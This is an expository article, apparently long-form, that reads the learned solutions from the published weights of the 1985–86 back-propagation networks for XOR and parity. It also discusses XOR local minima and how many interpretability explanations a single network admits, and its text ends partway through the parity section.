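# Reading learned solutions from the weights of XOR, encoder, parity and symmetry networks

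## The 1986 networks and what it means to read a solution from their weights

In 1985 and 1986 David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, at the University of California, San Diego, and Geoffrey Hinton, at Carnegie-Mellon University, published two accounts of back-propagation, a procedure for training a neural network on examples. A neural network is a set of simple computing elements, called units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Several of the networks they trained had nine units or fewer. They printed the weights of many of these networks and explained how each one got its answers, so a reader can check the explanations with a pocket calculator.

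The longer account, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), covers a long series of tasks. It came out as a technical report in September 1985 and again in 1986 as chapter 8 of the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. The shorter account, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), is a four-page letter in *Nature* of 9 October 1986. It keeps one of the earlier tasks and adds a new one.

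| Task | What the output must be | Where |
|---|---|---|
| XOR (exclusive-or) | 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on | 1985 report |
| Parity | 1 if an odd number of inputs is on | 1985 report |
| Encoder | a copy of an input pattern with one unit on, sent through a few units in between | 1985 report |
| Mirror symmetry | whether a row of inputs reads the same from both ends | both |
| Binary addition | the sum of two two-bit numbers | 1985 report |
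| Negation | a copy of the input bits, or their opposites if an extra bit is on | 1985 report |
| T versus C | whether a block figure is a T or a C, wherever it lies and however it is turned | 1985 report |
| Shift register | the starting pattern, moved two places to the left | 1985 report |
| Sequence completion | the four digits that two opening letters determine | 1985 report |
| Family trees | the person who stands in a given relation to a given person | *Nature* |

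### What one unit computes

In the simplest of these networks, the units are arranged in layers. The input units at the bottom hold the pattern, and the output units at the top hold the answer. Between them are the hidden units, whose activity the task does not specify. Each unit above the bottom layer multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, adds up the results, and adds its own constant, the bias. The total is the unit's net input, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns into an activity between 0 and 1.

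Take a unit with a bias of 6.3 and a weight of −4.2 from each of two inputs, and switch on only the first input:

net input = 6.3 + (−4.2 × 1) + (−4.2 × 0) = 2.1
activity = 1/(1 + e^−2.1) = 0.89

With both inputs on, the net input falls to −2.1 and the activity to 0.11. These numbers are for the output unit of the XOR network in the 1985 report, leaving out a third connection, from a hidden unit, that contributes almost nothing in these two cases.

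*Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) describes a bias as the negative of a threshold. A bias can be treated as the weight on an extra input that is always 1, so training adjusts it like any other weight. A unit with a negative bias is off until its inputs turn it on, which is how most people picture a neuron. A unit with a positive bias, like the one in the example, is on unless its inputs turn it off. Such units are common in the 1985 networks because negative weights predominated in all the simulations.

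The logistic function is a smoothed step. A net input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, 2.2 gives 0.9, and 5 gives 0.993. A unit is saturated if its activity is close to 0 or 1 on every input pattern. A saturated unit is easy to read because one can round its activity to 0 or 1 and treat the unit as a yes-or-no test on the input. Rumelhart and colleagues noticed that their hidden units tended toward these extremes, and attributed this to the shape of the curve, since growing weights push the activity toward 0 or 1. But they also found hidden units that settled at intermediate values when a task required it, so a reader has to check that a unit is saturated before treating it as a yes-or-no test.

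### Why a network needs hidden units

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, had studied machines that decide by weighing evidence: add up a set of weighted observations and answer yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. A network with no hidden units is a machine of this sort, with the raw inputs as its observations. Its limits show up already with two inputs. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. To compute XOR, the unit would have to satisfy four conditions at once, which the handbook chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* lists:

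- neither input on, output 0: 0 < θ
- only the second on, output 1: w₂ > θ
- only the first on, output 1: w₁ > θ
- both on, output 0: w₁ + w₂ < θ

The first condition requires θ to be positive. The next two put the sum of the weights above 2θ, and the last puts it below θ, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. Replacing the threshold with a logistic function does not help, because a logistic unit's output crosses 0.5 exactly where its net input crosses zero.

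The same fact can be shown geometrically by placing the four input patterns at the corners of a square and labeling each corner with its correct output. A threshold unit divides the square with a straight line. For AND (both inputs on) and OR (at least one on), a line can separate the corners labeled 1 from those labeled 0. For XOR, the two corners labeled 1 are diagonally opposite, so no single line can separate them from the other two. Two sets of points that one threshold unit can separate are called linearly separable; with more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs, only XOR and its opposite are not linearly separable, but Minsky and Papert pointed out that a threshold unit can compute only a small fraction of logical functions overall.

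Rumelhart and colleagues gave a more general explanation. A network without hidden units gives similar outputs to similar inputs, where similarity means overlap between the patterns. XOR requires the reverse, because 00 and 11 have nothing in common but must produce the same output. Parity is a more extreme case, since changing any single input flips the answer. In mirror symmetry, a single input unit provides no evidence either way, so adding up evidence from single inputs can't solve the problem.

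The output unit can compute XOR if it receives a third input that is on when the first two are both on. The four patterns then become corners of a cube, and a plane can separate the two classes. A hidden unit can supply this third input. With enough hidden units, some recoding of the input will support any mapping. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they didn't know how to find the weights. The perceptron convergence procedure is guaranteed to find correct weights for a single layer if any exist, but they had no comparable learning rule for several layers. They recorded their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", though they called the question an important one for research. Their own machines had an intermediate layer, but it was fixed, and Hinton argued that its units were not true hidden units because nothing in them was learned.

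Before 1986, neural network researchers had no general and practical rule in common use for training hidden units, though the frequent claim that no rule existed at all is too strong. Rumelhart and colleagues discussed the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly behaving units that could learn an internal representation, but only with symmetric connections and only by settling to equilibrium in two separate phases. The survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the efficient method of back-propagation to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, which did not mention neural networks, and its first application to them to a 1981 paper by Paul Werbos. David Parker and Yann Le Cun arrived at similar procedures around 1985. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's San Diego group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery.

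This is also why the authors had to look inside their networks. Correct outputs would have shown that the procedure worked, but both titles refer to representations, and the task doesn't specify the activity of the hidden units. The authors could find out what the units had learned to represent only by inspecting them. By their own account, they had not thought of the solutions to parity and symmetry beforehand.

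### Back-propagation in outline

Training starts with a pattern on the input units. A forward pass computes the activities layer by layer up to the output. The procedure then subtracts the outputs from their target values and sums the squared differences to get the error. A backward pass works out how much the error would change if each weight grew slightly. A weight between an input unit and a hidden unit affects the error through a chain: it changes the hidden unit's net input, which changes that unit's activity, then the output unit's net input, then its activity, and finally the error. Multiplying the effects along this chain gives the weight's effect on the error. The procedure then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. These steps repeat for hundreds or thousands of sweeps through all the training patterns. Training can halt in a local minimum, where the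 weights are not a solution but no small change to them lowers the error, though this rarely happened in the 1986 experiments.

The choice of target outputs affected the published weights. A logistic unit reaches 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so with those targets the weights would keep growing for as long as training lasted. The 1985 report typically used 0.1 and 0.9 instead, though it still called them 0 and 1. For the family trees, the error counted as zero once an output was above 0.8 when the target was 1, or below 0.2 when it was 0. The unit from the example should output 0.9 with one input on and 0.1 with both on, which requires net inputs of about 2.2 and −2.2. This gives a bias of 6.6 and a common weight of −4.4, close to the 6.3 and −4.2 reached in training.

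The other choice was to start from small random weights. If all the weights start out equal, every hidden unit has the same activity and receives the same error signal, so the units remain identical. Random starting values make them differ. The values should be small because the size of a weight change depends on the slope of the logistic function, which is steepest at an activity of 0.5 and nearly flat at the ends. At a net input of 5, the slope is less than a thirtieth of its maximum, so a unit saturated at the wrong end hardly learns. In the *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues drew the starting weights for the symmetry network uniformly from the range −0.3 to 0.3, which keeps a unit with only a few inputs near the middle of the curve.

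Random starting weights also mean that training on the same task can produce different solutions. The handbook's smallest example is a chain of one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit that has to copy the input to the output. One solution has positive weights and negative biases, so the input turns on the hidden unit, which turns on the output. The other has negative weights and positive biases, so the hidden unit is on by default and keeps the output off. When the input comes on, it turns off the hidden unit, which lets the output come on. Both solutions give the same outputs, so only the weights or the hidden unit's activity show which one a run has found.

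### Four things an explanation can deliver

To read a solution from the weights is to get from a diagram full of numbers to an account of how the network produces its answers. A full account delivers four things:

1. It gives the right output on every possible input.
2. It states in words what each hidden unit tests.
3. It shows why the weights must have the pattern they have.
4. It lets a reader build a working network by hand, for larger inputs as well.

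A single unit that computes AND can illustrate them. It has a bias of −15 and two weights of 10. Its net input is −15 with no input on, −5 with one and 5 with both, so it is right on all four patterns. In words, it tests whether both inputs are on. The pattern of the weights is that each one alone must fall short of the threshold while the two together exceed it, which requires both to be positive. To build the unit for n inputs, one keeps every weight at 10 and sets the bias to −10(n − 0.5). The net input is then 5 if every input is on and −5 or lower if any is missing.

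The first requirement is easy to check in networks of this size. Six inputs allow 64 patterns, and one can run them all. In most of the 1985 tasks the training set already contained every pattern, so there were no new ones to test. The authors report that when a small network had trained on only some of the patterns, it sometimes found a solution that failed on the rest. The requirement also applies to the explanation. If the account describes a hidden unit as performing a certain test, one should be able to replace the unit with that test, recompute the outputs, and still get every answer right.

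It is always possible to describe what a unit tests, if only by listing the patterns that turn it on. Hinton similarly pointed out that whether a concept sits in one unit or spreads over many depends on the language used to describe it, and that one can always invent a language in which each unit stands for a single thing. The second requirement is therefore meaningful only if the description uses terms from the task, such as a count of active inputs or a mismatch between two halves, and is much shorter than the list of patterns. The authors warned that hidden units are often hard to describe this way.

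The third requirement concerns the pattern of the weights more than their exact values. Multiplying a threshold unit's bias and all its weights by the same positive number doesn't change its decisions. With a bias of 6.3 and weights of −4.2, the unit stays on with one active input and turns off with two because the bias is 1.5 times the size of each weight. Any ratio between 1 and 2 would have the same effect. An explanation that meets this requirement separates the properties of the weights that the task requires from those that result from the targets or the random start.

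Building the network by hand is the most severe test, since a misreading that other tests missed will probably produce a wrong output. Extending the design to larger inputs raises a concern that Minsky and Papert had already raised about their own machines. They showed that for certain functions the ratio between weights can grow faster than exponentially with the number of input points, so that a design that is correct on paper needs more precision than any simple device can store. So it is fair to ask how fast the weights grow in each recipe.

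The explanation of the family-tree network meets some of these requirements but not others. The network learned 100 of 104 facts about two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, and then got the remaining four right. Rumelhart and colleagues described three of the six hidden units that received the identity of the first person in each fact. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, one encoded the person's generation, and one encoded the branch of the family. To make the weights easier to interpret, they had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that a weight stayed large only if it helped to reduce the error. Their reading of those three units is persuasive, but they did not describe the other three, argue that the weights had to take this form, or explain how to build such a network by hand.

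## XOR: one hidden unit that detects a single input pattern

XOR is the smallest task that needs a hidden unit, and its networks are small enough to check by hand against all four requirements. It is also two-input parity and a step in binary addition, so its solution reappears inside larger networks.

### The hand-designed network

Rumelhart and colleagues began with a network they had designed themselves. Two inputs connect to one hidden unit and directly to the output unit, and all four connections have a weight of +1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. Its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

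With no input on, the output unit receives 0 and stays off. With one input on, it receives 1, which exceeds its threshold of 0.5, and comes on. With both on, it receives 2 from the inputs and −2 from the hidden unit, a total of 0, so it stays off. Without the hidden unit, the output unit would compute OR. The hidden unit detects the one pattern on which OR and XOR differ, and turns the output unit off for that pattern.

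In this architecture, a threshold hidden unit has to single out one input pattern. It can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs. Two of the 14 are constant and four copy or invert one input, so they add nothing the output unit doesn't already have. The remaining eight are on for exactly one pattern or off for exactly one pattern, and any of them works. Reversing the correct answer at any one corner of the XOR square leaves three corners with one answer and the fourth with the other, so a line can separate them. The output unit can draw that line using the direct connections, and the hidden unit then corrects the answer at the reversed corner.

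### The trained network

The best-known XOR network in the 1985 report has the same five connections. Training took 558 sweeps with a learning rate of 0.5 (the learning rate sets the size of each weight change) and gave these values:

- each input to the hidden unit: −6.4
- bias of the hidden unit: 2.2
- each input to the output unit: −4.2
- hidden unit to output unit: −9.4
- bias of the output unit: 6.3

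All the weights are negative and both biases are positive. In the hand-designed network, the four weights from the inputs are positive, and the thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5 amount to negative biases. Only the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit has the same sign in both. The four outputs follow from a few lines of arithmetic:

| Inputs | Hidden net input | Hidden activity | Output net input | Output activity |
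|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2.2 | 0.900 | 6.3 − 8.5 = −2.2 | 0.10 |
| 01 | 2.2 − 6.4 = −4.2 | 0.015 | 6.3 − 4.2 − 0.1 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2.2 − 6.4 = −4.2 | 0.015 | 6.3 − 4.2 − 0.1 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 2.2 − 12.8 = −10.6 | 0.000 | 6.3 − 8.4 = −2.1 | 0.11 |

The hidden unit is on only when both inputs are off. The output unit is on by default, and either the hidden unit or both inputs together can turn it off. These two cases are the two patterns on which XOR is 0.

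Rumelhart and colleagues described this solution as a sort of mirror image of the hand-designed one, and the two are more closely related than that phrase suggests. Swapping on and off at both inputs leaves XOR unchanged, so the hand-designed network still computes XOR if each input x is replaced by 1 − x and the constants are collected into the biases. The hidden unit then has weights of −1 and a bias of 0.5, so it turns on only for the input 00. The output unit has weights of −1 from each input and −2 from the hidden unit, and a bias of 1.5. Multiplying the output unit's numbers by 4.2, which changes none of its decisions, gives −4.2, −4.2, −8.4 and 6.3. The trained network has exactly these input weights and this bias, but its weight from the hidden unit is −9.4. Because the trained hidden unit reaches only 0.90, it contributes about −8.5 to the output unit, close to the −8.4 in the scaled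 network.

The agreement comes from the targets of 0.9 and 0.1, which make the bias one and a half times the direct weight and the hidden unit's effect twice the direct weight. The effect is twice as large because the hidden unit alone must turn the output unit off as strongly as both inputs do together. The hand-designed network has the same proportions because its threshold is halfway between the totals it has to separate.

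XOR itself requires much less. The output bias must be between one and two times the size of a direct weight, so that one input leaves the output unit on and two turn it off. It must also be smaller than the size of the hidden unit's weight to the output, so that the hidden unit can turn the output unit off alone. The hidden unit's bias must be positive and smaller than the size of each of its input weights. The trained values satisfy all of these conditions with room to spare: 4.2 < 6.3 < 8.4, 6.3 < 9.4 and 0 < 2.2 < 6.4.

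Replacing the hidden unit with the test it supposedly performs also supports the explanation. If its activity is exactly 1 on 00 and exactly 0 otherwise, the outputs become 0.04, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.11, which are still correct. XOR has only two inputs, so a general method for more inputs has to come from parity.

### Why the weights came out negative

Negative weights predominated in all the 1985 simulations, and Rumelhart and colleagues explained this by what happens early in training. Small random weights are as likely to push an output the wrong way as the right way, and squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An output unit that gives 0 or 1 at random has an average squared error of 0.5 per pattern, while one that always gives 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The output unit can settle at 0.5 if the units that feed it turn off, so training on a difficult task first turns the hidden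 units off. One way to do this is to make the weights from the inputs negative. Some weights become positive later, as the network starts to get the task right, but most stay negative, so a hidden unit is often on unless its inputs turn it off.

This explanation is plausible and accounts for the negative weights into the hidden unit, but not for the positive bias, which must have risen or stayed high while training was supposedly turning the unit off. The 1985 report does not include weights from partway through an XOR run, which would show the order of events.

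There may also be a geometric reason. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, calculated the share of possible weight settings for which a single threshold unit computes each function of two inputs. The unit detects "neither input on" in 2/48 of the settings and "both inputs on" in only 1/48. Detecting "both" is rarer because each weight must fall short of the threshold while their sum exceeds it, whereas detecting "neither" only requires each weight to outweigh the bias. These shares don't depend on the overall scale of the weights, because multiplying a unit's weights and threshold by the same positive number doesn't change the function it computes. A unit with random starting weights is therefore twice as likely to begin as a crude detector of 00 as of 11. However, this advantage applies only at the start, and training moves the weights far from their initial values.

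### Two hidden units and sixteen solutions

Rumelhart and colleagues also trained XOR networks in which the inputs connected to the output only through two hidden units. This design is known as the 2-2-1 network, after the number of units in each layer. It has nine adjustable parameters (six weights and three biases).

Yves Chauvin, a student in the San Diego laboratory, used this layout to study how the number of hidden units affects training time. With a learning rate of 0.25, networks with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations of each pattern to reach an error of 0.01 per pattern, while networks with 32 needed about 120. Rumelhart and colleagues summarized these results with the formula P = 280 − 33 log₂H, where P is the number of presentations and H is the number of hidden units. Each doubling of the hidden units therefore reduced training by about 33 presentations, up to about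 40 units. With eight hidden units, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from about 450 presentations to about 68, but still higher rates made training unstable.

With only two hidden units, all the solutions can be listed. Bland first treated all three units as threshold units. Each can compute 14 functions, which gives 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 combinations, and 16 of these compute XOR. Drawing all nine weights and biases at random from the same range produces one of the 16 with a probability of about 0.00076, or roughly one in 1,300.

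In all 16 solutions, each hidden unit singles out one input pattern, as the hidden unit in the smaller network does. The other two patterns share a hidden code, so they must have the same target output. The hidden units therefore single out either 00 and 11 or 01 and 10. Each unit can turn on or off for its pattern, which gives four combinations, and the two units can be swapped, so there are 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 solutions. A hidden unit that copies one input can't be used with a unit that singles out a pattern. The copying unit splits the four patterns into two pairs, each with one pattern for each output, and the second unit can separate only one of those pairs.

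Two of Bland's networks illustrate the two families. In the first, one hidden unit computes OR, with weights of 13 and 13 and a bias of −6, and the other computes AND, with weights of 9 and 9 and a bias of −13. The output unit has weights of 14 from the OR unit and −15 from the AND unit, and a bias of −6, so it is on for "OR but not AND". In the second, one hidden unit detects the first input alone, with weights of 11 and −12, and the other detects the second input alone, with weights of −12 and 11. Both have a bias of −7. The output unit has weights of 14 and 14 and a bias of −6, and computes the OR of the two. With logistic units in place of threshold units, the activities are as follows:

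| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Output | First alone | Second alone | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second family occupies twice as much of the weight space as the first. Both give identical outputs, so nobody could tell from the outputs which family training produced.

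### A working network with the wrong labels

The catalogue is exact only for threshold units. Bland showed that switching to logistic units can make its labels wrong in either direction. One network with weights of about 1 computes XOR with threshold units, but with logistic units it outputs between 0.42 and 0.44 for all four patterns, because its net inputs are too small to move the activities far from 0.5. Multiplying all its weights by 100 makes the logistic version compute XOR almost perfectly.

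The opposite case is more instructive for reading weights, because treating its hidden units as simply on or off gives the wrong output for 00. Both inputs have weights of −5 to each of two hidden units, whose biases are 7 and −0.5. The hidden units' weights to the output unit are 13 and −37, respectively, and the output bias is −6. The network computes XOR correctly, with outputs of 0.001 for 00, 0.995 for 01 and 10, and 0.005 for 11. In Boolean terms, the first hidden unit is on unless both inputs are on, and the second is always off because its net input is never positive. If those labels were accurate, the output unit would follow the first hidden unit and come on for 00.

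The second hidden unit explains the discrepancy. On 00 its net input is −0.5 and its activity is 0.38, while on every other pattern its activity is below 0.005. Its weight of −37 to the output unit turns that 0.38 into an input of about −14, more than enough to turn the output unit off. So the unit does detect 00, but rounding at 0.5 erases the only distinction it makes. Rounding at 0.2 would have given labels that match one of the 16 solutions. A reader therefore has to consider the outgoing weight before deciding that an activity is small enough to ignore.

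Bland tested many millions of weight settings between −30 and 30 to find out whether such cases were new kinds of solution, and kept those with a total squared error below 0.01. Several thousand qualified. Their Boolean labels formed many more than 16 combinations, but each unfamiliar combination differed from one of the original 16 in the label of a single hidden unit, and the two labels always belonged to neighboring regions of the weight space. The solutions fell into 16 clusters, each centered on one of the original 16. He could move from any solution to the center of its cluster in small steps without leaving the set of solutions, but could not move between clusters this way. The error surface thus has 16 separate basins, which Bland likened to trays because their floors are flat. Back-propagation started inside a tray soon stops, so different runs within the same tray end with different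 weights but broadly the same explanation.

### The state in which training stuck

In hundreds of XOR runs, Rumelhart and colleagues saw training fail only twice. Both failures were in the 2-2-1 network and ended in the same state, which they called a local minimum. In their printed example, the hidden units have weights of −4.5 and 5.3 to the output unit, which has a bias of −0.8. The second input has large positive weights to both hidden units, so it turns both on when it is 1. The output unit's net input is then −4.5 + 5.3 − 0.8 = 0, so its activity is 0.5 on both 01 and 11.

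The network gets the other two patterns right. On 00 the hidden activities are 0.88 and 0.48, and the output is 0.10. On 10 they are 0.50 and 0.99, and the output is 0.90. The weights also show why training did not correct the outputs for 01 and 11. These patterns have the same hidden code but need opposite outputs, so their error signals cancel. To separate them, the first input would have to change a hidden unit's activity while the second input is on. But both hidden units are then at the flat end of the logistic function, where a small change in a weight has almost no effect.

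Training reached this state after 6,587 presentations of each pattern at a learning rate of 0.25. Further training only made the weights larger. With a learning rate of 0.5 or more, the network escaped. The growing weights suggest a slope that keeps getting gentler but never ends, while larger steps could escape either a flat region or a shallow local minimum. The two observations therefore don't settle whether this was a strict local minimum.

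They also did not say how often such failures occur. Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Scenes from Exclusive-Or*, trained 2-2-1 networks from random starting weights in ranges from ±0.1 to ±10. They counted a run as a failure if some output was still on the wrong side of 0.5 after 50,000 sweeps. Failures were rare when the starting weights were within about ±0.5, but the failure rate varied from 5% to 50% for ranges between ±2 and ±4. Kolen and Pollack concluded that the optimism of 1986 came from a narrow focus on small starting weights.

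Kolen and Pollack also mapped two-dimensional slices of the space of starting weights, using 40,000 short runs for each map. The boundaries between success and failure looked like fractals. When they trained the same kind of network on OR and sorted the results by the signs of the nine weights, starting points in one small region led to 37 different sign patterns within 200 sweeps. Because nearly identical starting weights could produce different networks, an explanation of one trained network's weights can't be assumed to hold for another with almost the same history.

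### Whether it was a local minimum

A run that fails within 50,000 sweeps may have reached a local minimum, or it may still be moving through a region where the error is nearly flat. Mathematicians distinguish the cases by looking at stationary points, where the error has no slope in any direction. A stationary point is a saddle if some nearby points have lower error, and a local minimum if none do. The dispute about XOR lasted about a decade, partly because participants studied different networks and meant different things by "minimum".

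Lisboa and Perantonis claimed in 1991 to have found true local minima in the 2-2-1 network. They used targets slightly inside 0 and 1, as the 1985 report had, and solved the equations for points with zero slope. In one type of solution, the network produces exactly the target outputs for two patterns and 0.5 for the other two. The 1985 network got stuck in this state.

Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved in 1996 that every stationary point with nonzero error in the smaller network, with one hidden unit and direct connections, is a saddle, so none is a local minimum. This is consistent with the 1985 results, in which both failures occurred with two hidden units. Bland reports that the same 1996 paper showed that one of the minima claimed by Lisboa and Perantonis, with all four outputs at 0.5, is also a saddle.

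Two later papers analyzed the 2-2-1 network itself. Hamey (1998) found that training could escape from every supposed local minimum along some path through the weight space, and concluded that XOR has no local minima. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999) counted a point as a local minimum if no nearby point has lower error, even if some have the same error. By that definition they found regions of local minima, in which one or both hidden units are saturated on at least two patterns. But they also concluded that every point with finite weights has a strictly descending path to zero error. The two results are compatible because a logistic unit reaches exactly 0 or 1 only with infinite weights. The minima are therefore at infinity, and a training run that drifts toward them always has a descending path out.

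Bland studied the same network numerically, with targets of 0 and 1. His definition of a local minimum included values that the error only approaches as the weights grow without limit. He started back-propagation from 2,744 weight settings, one for each combination of Boolean functions. Only 424 runs ended at a solution, including 16 that started at one. The other 85% stopped on plateaus or in trenches.

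He then searched for another way down from each stopping point, moving the weights in small steps that never raised the error. The search could go around obstacles, and it found a path to a solution from every stopping point. From the origin, where all nine numbers are zero, it found paths to all 16 solutions.

Bland applied the same search to the five examples that Lisboa and Perantonis had published. One is the same type as the 1985 state. Its error was still above 0.5 after 100,000 further sweeps of back-propagation, yet it had descending paths to two different solutions. The other four also had paths to solutions. Such paths are usually curved, and some weights first move away from their final values and later return. Back-propagation always takes the steepest direction, which on a plateau usually means making all the weights slightly larger.

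These results are weaker than a proof. A search in finite steps could in principle jump over a thin ridge, though Bland used very small steps to guard against this. He also changed the targets, so the error surface he searched was close but not identical to the one Lisboa and Perantonis had analyzed. Still, his results agree with the two analyses of the 2-2-1 network. The 1985 authors were right that their network was stuck, but probably wrong about why. The reason makes little difference for reading the weights, because in either case two patterns that need different outputs share one hidden code, and the saturated hidden units keep them together.

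### Many explanations for one network

Bland's 16 solutions are different kinds of network. A harder question is whether a single trained network has only one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this with XOR in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a paper in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm that a trained network carries out. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, which is small enough for a computer to try every possibility.

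The first test searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. It removed units and connections in every possible combination and ran what was left on XOR data. Of the resulting sub-networks, 85 had perfect accuracy.

For each of the 85 sub-networks, they then searched for ways to label its units as logic gates. They split a unit's activities into a low and a high range, called these 0 and 1, and recorded which gate the split produced. A label was acceptable if it was consistent with the labels of the units below. The sub-networks had an average of 535.8 complete sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

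Much of this abundance comes from the freedom to choose where to split a unit's activity levels. The paper's appendix gives an example from a different network with the same layer sizes. One of its first-layer units is most active with no input on, less active with one on, and least active with both on. Splitting between the lower two levels makes the unit a detector of "not both" (NAND), while splitting between the upper two makes it a detector of "neither" (NOR). Either choice fits the data if the labels of the other units change to match. One sub-network in this example had 24 acceptable sets of labels.

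In a second test, Méloux and colleagues started from a candidate algorithm and looked for places in the network that might carry it out. They used a stricter criterion based on interventions, copying the activity of the chosen units from a run on one input pattern into a run on another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Two candidate algorithms passed on every pair of patterns, in a total of 159 places, so even this causal test left more than one explanation.

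Their networks had no direct connections from input to output and always had at least two hidden layers, so the results may not apply to the 1985 network with one hidden unit. But one can run the same tests on that network by hand. It has five connections, and removing any of them makes at least one output wrong, so the only sub-network that computes XOR is the whole network. For example, without the connection from the first input to the output unit, the pattern 11 gives the output unit a net input of 2.1 and turns it on.

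The hidden unit's activities alone do not determine which label fits it. They are 0.90 on 00, 0.015 on 01 and 10, and 0.00002 on 11. Splitting them at 0.5 gives the label "neither", which is the explanation published in 1985. Splitting them at 0.001 gives "not both", which is also consistent with the data because the output unit could in principle compute XOR from the two inputs and a "not both" signal.

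We can test the labels "not both" and "neither" by running the network on 00 while setting the hidden unit's activity to 0.015, its value on 01. Under "not both", the hidden unit is on for both patterns, so the output should stay off. Under "neither", this change turns the hidden unit off, so it no longer suppresses the output, which should come on. The output unit's net input is 6.3 − 0.1 = 6.2, which gives an output of 0.998. The published label, "neither", correctly predicts the result here and for every other pair of patterns, while "not both" fails here.

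The larger networks have so many explanations mainly because they have more units than they need. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the two hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the test that began with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the test that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first test, and fewer than 2% did in the second. When they trained networks with three units per layer on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, which is consistent with spare units being a large part of the cause. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that reproduced their part of the computation.

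One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation need not be unique. If it predicts what the network does and lets people control the network, the existence of other explanations may not matter. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will be enough for people who want only one, since simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. They suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out.

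How well the reply succeeds depends on what the explanation is used for. The two labels for the 1985 hidden unit work equally well for predicting the four outputs, but they lead to different predictions when someone interferes with the unit. Anyone who wants to modify the network therefore has to know that the unit detects 00.

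## Parity: hidden units that count the active inputs

Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs. The output must be 1 if an odd number of them are on. As Stork and Allen explain in *N-bit parity neural network encoder*, a patent filed in 1992, digital memories and communication links use parity to catch errors. The sender stores the parity of a string of bits along with the string, and if one bit flips, the two no longer agree.

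Changing any one input flips the answer, so knowing only some of the inputs gives no information about it. Someone who knows three of four inputs still has even odds of guessing the parity, because the fourth input decides it. Minsky and Papert measured this property by the order of a function. In *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, Tesauro and Janssens (1988) informally describe the order as the smallest number of inputs that together give any information about the answer. For parity of N inputs, the order is N, the highest possible.

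### The counting solution

Rumelhart and colleagues drew an idealized version of the solutions their networks had reached. The network for four inputs has four hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. Every input has a weight of +1 to every hidden unit. The hidden units differ only in their biases, which are −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5, so the first turns on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. Their weights to the output unit are +1, −1, +1 and −1, in that order. The output unit has a bias of −0.5.

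| Active inputs | Hidden code | Sum from the hidden units | Output net input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1100 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1110 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The hidden units map the sixteen input patterns to five codes, one for each number of active inputs, which makes parity easier to compute. Turning on the first input must raise the output when an even number of the other inputs are on and lower it when an odd number are, so no fixed weight from that input to the output can work. But the third hidden unit always turns on when the count goes from two to three, where the output must rise, so one positive weight is enough.

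The table assumes threshold units. With logistic units, net inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 give activities of only 0.62 and 0.38, but multiplying every weight and bias by 10 brings the outputs above 0.99 for odd counts and below 0.01 for even ones. A network for N inputs uses N hidden units, with the series of biases continuing to −(N − 0.5). The largest weight or bias in magnitude therefore grows only in proportion to N, so Minsky and Papert's worry about weights does not apply, at least for this construction.

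With two inputs, the recipe gives one hidden unit that turns on when at least one input is active and another that turns on when both are. These are the OR and AND units in the first of Bland's two XOR networks.

### Reading the trained network

For the network they actually trained on four inputs, Rumelhart and colleagues printed the hidden codes but no weights. Training took 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns, at a learning rate of 0.5. The codes are enough to recover the sign of every weight. The unit that turns off at each step has to account for the change in the output:

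| Active inputs | Hidden code | Required output | Unit that has just turned off | Its weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | 0 | | |
| 1 | 1011 | 1 | second | negative |
| 2 | 1010 | 0 | fourth | positive |
| 3 | 0010 | 1 | first | negative |
| 4 | 0000 | 0 | third | positive |

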